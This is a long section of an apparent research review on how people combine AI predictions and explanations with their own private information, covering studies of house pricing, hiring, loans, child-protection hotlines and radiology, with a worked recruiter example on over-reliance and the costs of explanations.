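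### A photograph that only people saw

Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same facts and varied the notice. An earlier experiment varied the facts instead, to measure how much a private fact helps people who know that the AI lacks it. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to price fifteen houses. An AI model predicted the prices from five facts: street, city, bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. Some participants saw only those facts, and others also saw a photograph of the house. The researchers stressed that the AI had not been trained on the photographs.

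For each house, participants gave their own price. They then saw the AI's price with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted the AI's price as well as they could. The researchers recruited 120 people and kept 101 after removing outliers. The table gives the average size of the errors.

| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
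| Person adjusting the AI's price | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People without the photograph improved on the AI by about $3,000, which could easily be chance. People with it improved on the AI by about $15,000, or 9%, a statistically significant difference. They also did much better than they had without the AI, so they achieved complementarity.

People with photographs were still worse than the AI when they worked alone. In the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge. The photograph experiment suggests an exception for people who have information the AI lacks. A weaker judge can improve on a stronger one by adding new evidence, as long as they don't treat it as a reason to second-guess the rest of the stronger judge's assessment.

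The photograph reduced error by 20% for people working alone but by only 7.5% for people adjusting the AI's price. Some of that difference is overlap, since a photograph of a large house repeats information already given by the floor area. People may also have failed to use some of the information in the photograph, perhaps because they stayed too close to the AI's price. The experiment has no benchmark for the best possible use of a photograph, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

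Hemmer and colleagues suggest that a person could use feature importance to check whether her private information is unique or whether the AI has already taken it into account. They did not test this idea in their experiment, which included private information but no planted flawed rule or feature attribution. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025), a later journal paper, returns to their theme of sources of complementarity.

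A photograph is also easier to use than a phone call. Every house had one, so participants could form a routine for using it. The recruiter's call concerns one applicant out of perhaps hundreds, and she has nothing to add about the others. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people struggle with this variation from case to case.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

The photograph experiment did not show participants why the AI had set a price. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) also told people what information the AI lacked, but varied how much of its reasoning they read. Their preregistered experiment put 752 online participants in the role of hiring managers.

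Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right person to hire by weighting the three ratings by 1, 1.2 and 1.5 and turning the total into a probability, so personality fit counted most. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given only the education and experience ratings, along with ten past hiring decisions to learn from, which participants also studied. The researchers set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating but less accurate than people with it.

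An example shows how much the missing rating could matter. Suppose a candidate with a 3 on every rating has an even chance of being the right hire. A candidate with 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit then scores 1 + 1.2 − 3 = −0.8, which the formula converts into a 31% chance of being the right hire. This person looks like a good hire on education and experience alone, but a manager who accepts a recommendation to hire such a candidate will be wrong about two times in three.

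Participants judged twenty candidates without the personality rating and then twenty with it. Before the second set, the researchers told everyone that the AI did not have this rating and trained them again on the ten past decisions, now with the rating. For every candidate, participants made an initial decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, and received no feedback.

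All participants saw a recommendation, but what came before it varied by group. About a third saw only a spinning icon with the words "AI is thinking". Another third watched a brief passage of reasoning appear word by word, with one line of thought leading to the recommendation. The rest watched an extensive passage, also word by word, with three lines of thought leading to the same recommendation.

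| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once people had the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In every group, people disagreed with the AI more often once they had the rating, and their decisions became much more accurate. But among people who read the reasoning, agreement with the AI fell by about 9 points, compared with 11.5 points among people who read nothing, and accuracy rose by less. The length of the passage made no difference to agreement, although research on persuasion has generally found that longer arguments are more persuasive.

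The groups differed in the reasoning text they were shown, and neither anchoring nor ignorance of what the AI was missing explains the difference in their results. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but here the first answer was the participant's own, because everyone had to decide before seeing the recommendation. The recommendation may still have pulled people towards it afterwards, but the group without reasoning saw it too. The researchers also told every group what the AI was missing and trained them all to use the missing rating.

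The loss is smaller than the phrase "crowds out" suggests. People gained 3.2 fewer points of accuracy from the rating with extensive reasoning than with no reasoning, a reduction of about a sixth. This gain is the difference in accuracy between candidates shown with the rating and candidates shown without it, so it can shrink because people did worse with the rating or because they did better without it. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reading the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. That improvement accounts for part of the 3.2 points, so the harm to decisions made with the rating must be less than 3.2 points.

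A higher rate of agreement also does not show which recommendations people accepted, since the extra agreement would include both right and wrong ones. The smaller gain in accuracy indicates that, on balance, the extra agreement did not help once people had the rating, but it does not measure how often people caught the model's errors.

The participants were online workers judging invented candidates by a known formula, and Chen, Gao and Liang are unsure which way experts would differ. Experienced recruiters might trust their own knowledge more, or they might find it harder to resist reasoning in their own professional vocabulary.

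The reasoning also differed from a feature attribution. It was a written argument that weighed a candidate's strengths, considered doubts and came to a conclusion. A bar chart for the same candidate would have one bar for education and one for experience, with no argument joining them. Some of the effect could come from watching a careful train of thought unfold, which a chart doesn't provide. Charts and highlights can raise agreement too, as Schoeffer and colleagues found when they highlighted relevant words in biographies, so a chart might not be harmless either. The experiment combined private information with written reasons, but it had neither a planted flawed rule nor an attribution.

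### What the model lacks and why it decided

Telling people which inputs a model uses (feature transparency) and showing them its written reasoning provide different information, and each helps only someone who doesn't already have that information. The demand forecasters became more accurate when they learned which inputs the algorithm used, but the hiring managers benefited less from their private rating when they read the AI's reasons. These results look contradictory if both kinds of explanation are treated as "transparency".

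A recruiter can use a list of the system's inputs to check whether it already has the information she has. The forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study needed to know this to decide when to depart from the algorithm. The house buyers in Holstein and colleagues' study could learn most of it from feedback. In the hiring experiment, every group learned that the AI lacked the rating at the same time as they received it, before the second set of candidates, so the experiment can't show what effect telling them had.

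From an explanation of the AI's reasons, the recruiter can learn whether what she knows bears on a particular output. The hiring managers didn't need this, because personality fit counted for every candidate, whatever the AI had written about education and experience. They could also see both of those ratings themselves. It follows from Guo and colleagues' proof that a perfectly rational manager would have learned nothing from the explanation, because she already had all of the AI's inputs. The explanation was therefore only an argument for the AI's answer, and it left out personality fit, the most important rating.

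A low rating for personality fit is one more reason against a candidate, whereas the recruiter's private knowledge about parental leave only cancels a reason that the model may have used. She can't tell from a list of inputs whether the model used that reason for this applicant.

The earlier error rates for returning parents, 30.5% with the call alone and 6.5% with an accurate explanation as well, allow a rough comparison of the explanation's benefit and harm. If the explanation also persuades her to accept some marks that rest on the gap, even though she knows about the leave, she is wrong on 95% of those marks instead of 5%. Marks based on the gap make up 70% of the group, so accepting a share p of them adds 0.7 × 90 × p percentage points to her error rate.

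| Gap-based marks she accepts because the explanation persuades her | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 4% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 19.1% |
| 38% | 30.4% |

If the explanation persuaded her about as often as the written reasoning persuaded the hiring managers, an increase of about 4 points, she would lose a tenth of the benefit. She would be no better off than without an explanation only if she accepted about 38% of the gap-based marks. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the hiring experiment measured persuasion in a different task and with a different kind of explanation.

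A complete feature attribution chart names the model's inputs as well as scoring them, so it could help the recruiter in the way that a list of inputs helped the forecasters. A chart of only the largest bars could not, because it leaves out some inputs. Adding a line under it that names what the system never receives would supply the missing information with little effort.

The calculation also assumes that the recruiter connects the gap shown in the chart with the leave she knows about, and sees that each matters because of the other. One experiment, which also used an employment gap, has tested whether people make this connection.

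### A two-year gap and a certificate course

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how people deciding on loans use AI risk predictions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes his second experiment, in which participants considered a loan application that an AI had labelled "high risk". The applicant had a two-year employment gap, which may or may not have been the reason for the label.

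Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had driven the label. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate and had not lost a job, which is what people commonly assume. Only the participant knew this benign reason for the gap. Participants then stated again how much they would pay for the explanation.

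The certificate should have raised the price. Once participants knew about it, they were in the same position as the recruiter after her phone call, and they could use the explanation to decide whether to reject the label.

Instead, the average price fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher led participants through the reasoning that connects the private fact with the explanation, and the increase was then 23.7%. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) concludes that people undervalue explanations even when these complement their private information and make their decisions more accurate.

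Paying less for the explanation is not always a mistake. A participant who was sure that the gap was behind the label would think she already had her answer once she knew about the certificate. How much the explanation helps depends on whether that belief is right. In the recruiter's case, it prevents 24 errors in every hundred cases when 30% of the marks rest on a dismissal record, but only 4 when 5% do. The rise in price after the walkthrough suggests that many participants had not reasoned this far, although a walkthrough can also hint at the answer the experimenter wants.

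Chan's experiment comes closest to the recruiter's situation. It has a suspicious-looking gap, an innocent reason that only the person knows, and an explanation that would show whether the gap mattered. However, its main result is a price, so it doesn't show how often people who have both the reason and the explanation override the wrong label. The recruiter example therefore remains an illustration on that point.

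## Professionals who see what the model cannot

Most participants in the experiments on private information took part online, judging houses or invented job candidates for a small payment. Professionals are trained, and they often learn things about a case that the model does not receive. An employment counsellor meets the jobseeker, for example, and a child-protection hotline worker hears what the caller is worried about. Several research teams have studied how such professionals respond to a model's advice, either in their daily work or on records of real patients.

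### Counsellors who disagreed with a model about graduates

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must rate each new jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. In the experiment, a model trained with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, rated the risk first. The counsellor could keep or replace its rating, and then stated her confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

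The researchers randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw the model's rating and its risk score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw six features that SHAP picked out. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the score most.

The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from how those who saw no explanations changed the ratings, because nobody had asked the counsellors directly. These counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people with a college education, whereas the model tended to rate them as higher risk. College education was the only feature on which the researchers identified a disagreement between the counsellors and the model.

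To check the final ratings, they collected data in December 2021 on who had become long-term unemployed. They then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Explanations lowered the share of correct final ratings by 3.5 percentage points where college education was not among the six strongest features, and by about 14 points where it was.

The harm was greatest when counsellors changed the rating. The table gives the effect of seeing an explanation, calculated from Wan and colleagues' estimates.

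| What the counsellor did with "high" | College education among the six features | Change in share correct | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it | No | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| Kept it | Yes | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
| Lowered it | No | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Lowered it | Yes | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

Counsellors chose which ratings to lower, and the explanation may have changed their choices, so the rows do not compare the same cases. The same estimates suggest that the counsellors' belief about graduates had some value. Lowered ratings were right more often in the college cases than in the others, by about 27 points among counsellors without explanations and about 5 points among those with them.

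Wan and colleagues think a displayed feature that clashes with people's beliefs draws their attention away from other things that matter. Without the display, a counsellor might have lowered a graduate's risk rating because he had two interviews lined up. If the display listed "college education" as a reason for high risk, she might have lowered it just because she thought the reason was absurd.

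Explanations that matched the counsellors' beliefs made them more confident. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), identified seven features, such as age and past long-term unemployment, that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings. When at least four of the seven appeared in the display, explanations raised confidence by 0.28 points more than when none did. The difference fell to 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two matches. The counsellors had seen the model's rating before they gave their own, so the seven features reflect both how the model works and what the counsellors believed.

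Judging ratings by actual outcomes gives counsellors credit for private information that proves correct. If a counsellor lowers a rating because the jobseeker has told her about an offer, and he takes the job, the measure counts her as right. But the data do not show why she lowered it. A colleague who lowered it because graduates usually find work would have made the same entry. The researchers could infer beliefs only about features in their data, such as a college degree, which the model already had. Wan and colleagues accept that, in another setting, people's beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks.

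Accuracy falls both when counsellors leave wrong ratings in place and when they reverse right ones, so it does not show how often they catch the model's errors. If a high rating leads to extra help that works, a correct warning will look like a mistake a year later. The pandemic also reached Europe during the trial and made the labour market unusual. Because there were only six centres, local differences in graduates' prospects could account for some of the effect. The experiment included a feature attribution but no planted flawed rule, and it did not record any information that counsellors had and the model lacked.

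### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the workers who handle calls to its child-maltreatment hotline. For each call, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. She has the caller's account and can search the county's records, including the family's earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The score condenses those records into a number from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

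A software fault then created an accidental experiment by making some database searches return zero when the true count was higher. Some scores were therefore wrong, though most were close to the right value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from correct data and compared them with those shown on screen. The workers had seen only the score, without an explanation or the inputs behind it.

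Workers often went against scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low and in 15% of the other investigated cases.

Wrong flags made less difference. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of those that the recalculated score would not have flagged, although every override needed a supervisor's approval. The recalculated score could itself have been mistaken about a child, so some of these "wrong" flags may have been right.

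Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) are more cautious in a longer, later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reporting that only 41 cases in their sample were flagged by mistake. With so few cases, a share such as 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference from 66% could be due to chance. Workers were also more likely to investigate these cases than similar unflagged ones, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the team's strict threshold for significance, but both hint at over-reliance on the flags.

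The fault did not affect cases at random, either. Among cases with the same correct score, those with a displayed score that was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of investigation. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The children in these cases seem to have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. The workers may have responded to danger they heard about in the call or read about in the file, without noticing that the score was wrong.

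Workers did not simply ignore the tool, since the share of cases deserving a flag that they investigated rose from 65% before it arrived to 77% afterwards. The tool gave no reasons for a low score, and nothing on the screen indicated that the caller's account was irrelevant. Workers had private information (the call, and the true contents of records that the fault had turned into zeros), but they saw no attributions, and the errors came from bad data rather than a flawed rule.

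### Randomised trials of risk scores

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a Colorado county. The trial began in November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could consult a score for each child's risk of removal to foster care.

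The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. The workers knew this, and their training included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history might get a high score even though the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect.

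Access to the score reduced children's injury-related hospital visits by 6 percentage points, or 29%. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later, although that difference falls just short of conventional significance.

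The teams' written notes suggest how the score helped. When workers had a number summarizing the family's past, they paid more attention to the new allegation, to every child in the report and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score may have saved workers from searching the family history, so they could put more effort into what the model did not cover.

The score also seems to have corrected a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated the two groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

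All the workers in the trial had information that the score left out, so the trial cannot show how much that information contributed. It also included no attribution and no planted flawed rule.

In a second randomised trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Outcomes improved in Northampton with more intervention where the score was high, but the Colorado teams improved without this increase, so better outcomes alone do not show that staff were correcting the model.

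### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The child-protection trials varied who saw a score but not what the workers knew. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) varied both. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Some readings came with an AI's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

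The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. It used only the X-ray, so the history was information only the radiologists could use, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history, as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so each contained useful information that the other lacked. Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the AI's predictions brought them no closer to that verdict on average, although it moved them 18% closer to the AI's assessments.

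The AI was also not detectably more useful to radiologists who had the history. It should have been more useful to them if the history had helped them tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

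Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with an equation for how a person revises her view:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times likelier its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already has. In the best-fitting version, d is close to 1 and b is smaller, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated its evidence as entirely new, although they had studied the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues described this neglect of overlap in theory.

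An invented case shows how the second mistake can do harm. A radiologist has seen a shadow on the X-ray, has read the history, and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The AI responds to the same shadow with an output that is three times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the output adds nothing to what she has seen, she should stay at 20%. If she treats it as new evidence, she moves to 43%. If she also halves its weight (b = 0.5), she moves to 30%. If she recommends treatment for any chance above 25%, either shift changes her decision, even though the AI has given her no new information.

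Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI's help cannot do harm if the person's only mistake is giving it too little weight, but it can if the person neglects the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. They conclude that hospitals would do best to let either the AI or the radiologist decide most cases alone, and seldom have the radiologist decide with the AI's help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to assisted radiologists.

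The specialists' average shows where they agreed, which may differ from the truth, and because they had read the patient histories, it may favour radiologists who had read them too. The findings held under several other definitions of the right answer. The radiologists were reading past cases, so they could not order another test. CheXpert is an old classifier, and it lacked the histories partly because privacy rules make such data hard to obtain for training. The radiologists had information that the AI lacked, but the AI had no planted flawed rule and gave probabilities without any explanation.

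The radiologists double counted even though they had been told that the AI had only the X-ray. A list of the model's inputs had helped the demand forecasters studied by Balakrishnan and colleagues, but the radiology team told every radiologist what the AI had, so it is not known whether uninformed radiologists would have done worse.

### Records, experience and the display

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the calls and the records was a key reason the call workers made their corrections. But the employment counsellors usually met their clients in person, and many of the X-rays came with a patient history, so having such information does not guarantee that people use it well.

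How easily people can combine a private fact with a model's output may depend on the kind of fact. An allegation of abuse is evidence in its own right, and some allegations require a county to investigate whatever the score. A patient's history often changes the meaning of something that both the radiologist and the AI have already seen. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, and cancer is more likely without one. The recruiter's phone call resembles the cough. If the comparison holds across such different jobs, she will find it harder to combine her private fact with the model's output than a call worker will to combine an allegation with the score.

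Experience gives limited protection against a model's errors. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. About 60% of the radiologists had already used AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and others, which found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their baseline performance predicted how the AI would affect them. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' vignette trial followed a biased model.

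Feedback may matter more than years of service. The employment counsellors never learned whether their ratings had been right, so a counsellor could hold the same untested belief about graduates for a whole career and had no way to find out which of her overrides had been mistakes.

The display is the hardest factor to assess because only the employment experiment compared professionals with and without a feature attribution. In that experiment, the attribution made decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what might have happened in Allegheny County if the screen had shown the inputs behind the score. If it had listed "earlier referrals: 0" as a reason for a low score, a worker who had the family's file open and saw four earlier referrals could have known at once that the input was wrong. But workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file, and then they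 would probably have missed more of the children whose scores were too low.

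## Why people skip explanations or are persuaded by them

Even an accurate explanation can fail if people never look at it or if they trust it too much, as the Allegheny workers might have done with a summary. A recruiter who doesn't read her chart won't learn from it that the employment gap led to the mark, and one who finds the chart convincing may leave the mark in place even though she knows enough to reverse it.

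### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Chan's main experiment tested whether people look at an explanation when it could make a profitable decision uncomfortable. People recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered pairs of unemployed borrowers, each of whom had asked for a real $10,000 loan. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports 2,512 participants. Chan had planned for 2,500 in the preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

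Some participants earned a flat bonus of 50 cents, and others earned $1 if the loan succeeded for the lender. Depending on their group, they could choose whether to see the AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both. The fullest explanation gave SHAP scores for the high-risk borrower's finances, race and gender.

About 80% of people chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. People whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the prediction more often than others did, yet they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. That difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial. People therefore seem to have skipped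 the explanation to avoid learning something that would set their bonus against their sense of fairness, rather than to avoid extra reading.

Skipping an explanation matters only if reading it would have changed the decision. Chan found that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the risk rating. This was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people followed the AI even after seeing the bias. If the 55% who skipped the explanation would have responded to it in the same way, skipping it lowered the share of equal decisions by about 4 percentage points. The extra skipping among people with a stake in repayment would account for less than 1 point of that. The true figures could be larger, because people who suspect that an explanation will change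 their minds have the most reason to avoid it.

Other participants disapproved of this avoidance. They could pay a little to cut the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, and their cuts were 51% larger when that person had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

The experiment had a feature attribution and a rule that many people would find objectionable, but participants had no private information. The recommendation was also the profitable one, so the AI was not making the kind of error that a recruiter could correct with a phone call. A recruiter may feel less discomfort about such a rule, because a bar labelled "employment gap" doesn't look like a bias against mothers. She may still avoid the chart if her employer rewards her for filling posts quickly, because doubts about a mark would mean more work.

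### What a private fact should do to the price

The second experiment in Chan (2025), *Value of AI Explanations*, removed the question of fairness. The average price people would pay for an explanation fell by about a quarter once they knew the innocent reason for a borrower's employment gap, and rose by almost as much when Chan walked them through the logic. The preregistered design makes it possible to separate curiosity from usefulness.

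Each participant read about a past loan applicant whom an AI had labelled a high default risk, and predicted whether the applicant had repaid. Before predicting, participants stated the most they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. The computer then drew a random price. Participants who had offered at least that much bought the explanation at the random price, and the rest went without. Because the offer determined whether participants bought the explanation but not how much they paid, they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

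She then received a private note giving the innocent reason for the gap and stated her price again. The AI had learned from data in which most gaps did follow a dismissal.

Chan varied two other things between people. Half were to see any explanation they bought before making their prediction, and half only after they had locked it in. An explanation that arrives afterwards cannot improve the prediction, so the price people offer for it measures curiosity. Half of each group also saw a short guide that set out two cases:

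- If the explanation names the gap, the note undermines the label.
- If it names some other feature, the note has no bearing on the label.

The plan called for 1,000 participants, 250 in each of the four groups.

With the recruiter's invented figures, the explanation saves her no errors before the phone call and 24 per hundred cases after it. If she earned $1 for each correct verdict, learning about the leave should raise what she would pay for the explanation by 24 cents per case.

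Everyone first stated a price without the note, so some of the fall may come from answering the same question twice. People can lose interest, or feel that the note has satisfied their curiosity. But people who saw the guide answered in the same order and raised their price, so order alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Reading an explanation usually takes a recruiter a click and a minute of attention rather than money, and much hiring software could put the chart behind a link. If Chan's result holds in that setting, a recruiter who has just heard about an applicant's leave would be less inclined to open the chart, although she is the one who could use it.

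### A glance at the scores

Putting the chart on the main screen would remove the click, but people may still barely look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident while trying to study trust in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Online participants predicted whether each of fifteen university students would finish their degree or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about eleven of the students.

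The analysis covers 283 people. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw feature scores as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart, or as text. In the second of two rounds, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, even though they had all passed an ordinary attention test.

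That figure probably overstates the neglect. The instruction came with the easiest case, in which every participant's first choice was right and the AI agreed. Some participants may also have read it but chosen not to give an answer they knew was wrong. Still, the timings suggest neglect too. People spent under five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, and they took only about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

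Participants did not seem careless about the task itself. Their final choices were right 75.1% of the time when made in under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than twenty, presumably because people spent longer on difficult cases. When a suggestion confirmed what they already thought, they saw little reason to study the scores.

This habit is harmless if the recruiter remembers the phone call, because she disagrees with the mark and is likely to look at the chart. But if she has no call to remember and, like the model, counts gaps against candidates, the mark confirms her view and she moves on. She then misses the bar showing that the model had nothing to go on except the gap.

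Effort also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports a pattern that Vasconcelos and her colleagues noticed in earlier experiments where explanations had not reduced over-reliance. On easy tasks, checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the work, and on hard tasks the explanation was often as difficult to understand as the task. By that account, checking should be easy for the recruiter with the phone call, who only has to read one label and compare it with one fact. A recruiter without the call would first have to make one to learn that fact.

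### Advice that ends the search

She may decide not to. This report has so far assumed that the recruiter knows about the parental leave, but she learned of it on a call that took time, and the model's mark can affect whether she makes the call.

Suppose she knows only about the gap and thinks there is a 50% chance of a dismissal. A right verdict is worth $100 to the company and a wrong one nothing. A call would settle the question but cost $30 of her time. Without a model, she would guess right half the time, so the call adds $50 and she makes it. With a model whose marks are right 80% of the time, the call would add only $20, less than its cost, so she accepts the model's verdict.

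| | Does she call? | Verdicts that are right | Value after her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Yes | 100% | $70 |
| Model right 80% of the time | No | 80% | $80 |

The recruiter reasoned correctly and the company gains $10 per applicant on average, but one applicant in five now gets a wrong verdict.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies this problem in a general model where a rational person receives advice, chooses how much more to find out at a cost, and then acts. The paper judges the advice by the quality of the final action and leaves out the search cost, because the person deciding often bears it privately.

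They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as dismissed and not dismissed. This result doesn't cover the example above because their model assumes that the effort of finding out depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a person who is already 80% sure can settle the matter with less effort than one who is 50% sure. A phone call takes the same effort however sure the recruiter is. When the effort is fixed like this, advice can stop a person from searching even if there are only two possibilities.

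With three possibilities, advice can do harm even under their assumption about costs. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition may be mild, severe or one that treatment would make worse. The value of treatment is 1 in the mild case, 3 in the severe case and −3 in the third. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make her sure enough to skip the tests, although they would have improved her decision.

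When harmful advice of this kind exists, making it more informative can lower the quality of decisions before raising it, so modestly useful advice can be worse than none. Making advice easier to interpret, for example by adding an explanation, can also lower the quality of decisions. However, these results are purely theoretical, and the model behind them does not include feature attributions.

People can also shift their search for information instead of stopping it. The Colorado social workers who had a risk score seem to have spent less effort on the family's history and more on the new allegation, which the score left out. The danger that people stop searching is greatest when the mark and the phone call are about the same question, as they are for the recruiter.

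### Good reasons for wrong answers

People who do read an explanation may find it too convincing. The clearest measurements of this come from arguments that language models write to support their answers. These arguments may not reflect how the models reached those answers.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how an AI's medical reasoning affected 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, whom the paper often calls physicians. Each student read fifteen cases and, for each case, divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each drug was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, and divided the points again. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw the model's medical reasoning. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases, and the students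 had been right in 61.7% of a separate set of questions.

Seeing the AI's reasoning raised the points students gave the correct drug by 6.3 when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that the model writes equally fluent reasons whether it is right or wrong, and that readers treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. The students also became more certain after reading reasons for wrong answers.

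The average effect was a gain of about 3.3 points because the AI was usually right. The same two effects would produce an average loss if the AI were right in fewer than about 44% of cases. An AI that is right in most cases can still fall below that 44% for the people a flawed rule affects. In the recruiter's example, only 30.5% of the marks on returning parents are right. If reasons had the same effects there as on the students, they would produce an average loss of about 1.5 points, while the company's figures for all applicants could still show a gain.

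Stating the AI's uncertainty did not protect the students. Some saw advice such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A" instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, these students did 6.6 points worse with reasons than without, compared with 3.1 points worse for those who saw a single recommendation. Knowledge did not protect them either. In an exploratory analysis, students who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI erred. The experiment did not include a planted flawed rule, and the students worked from the same case description as the AI.

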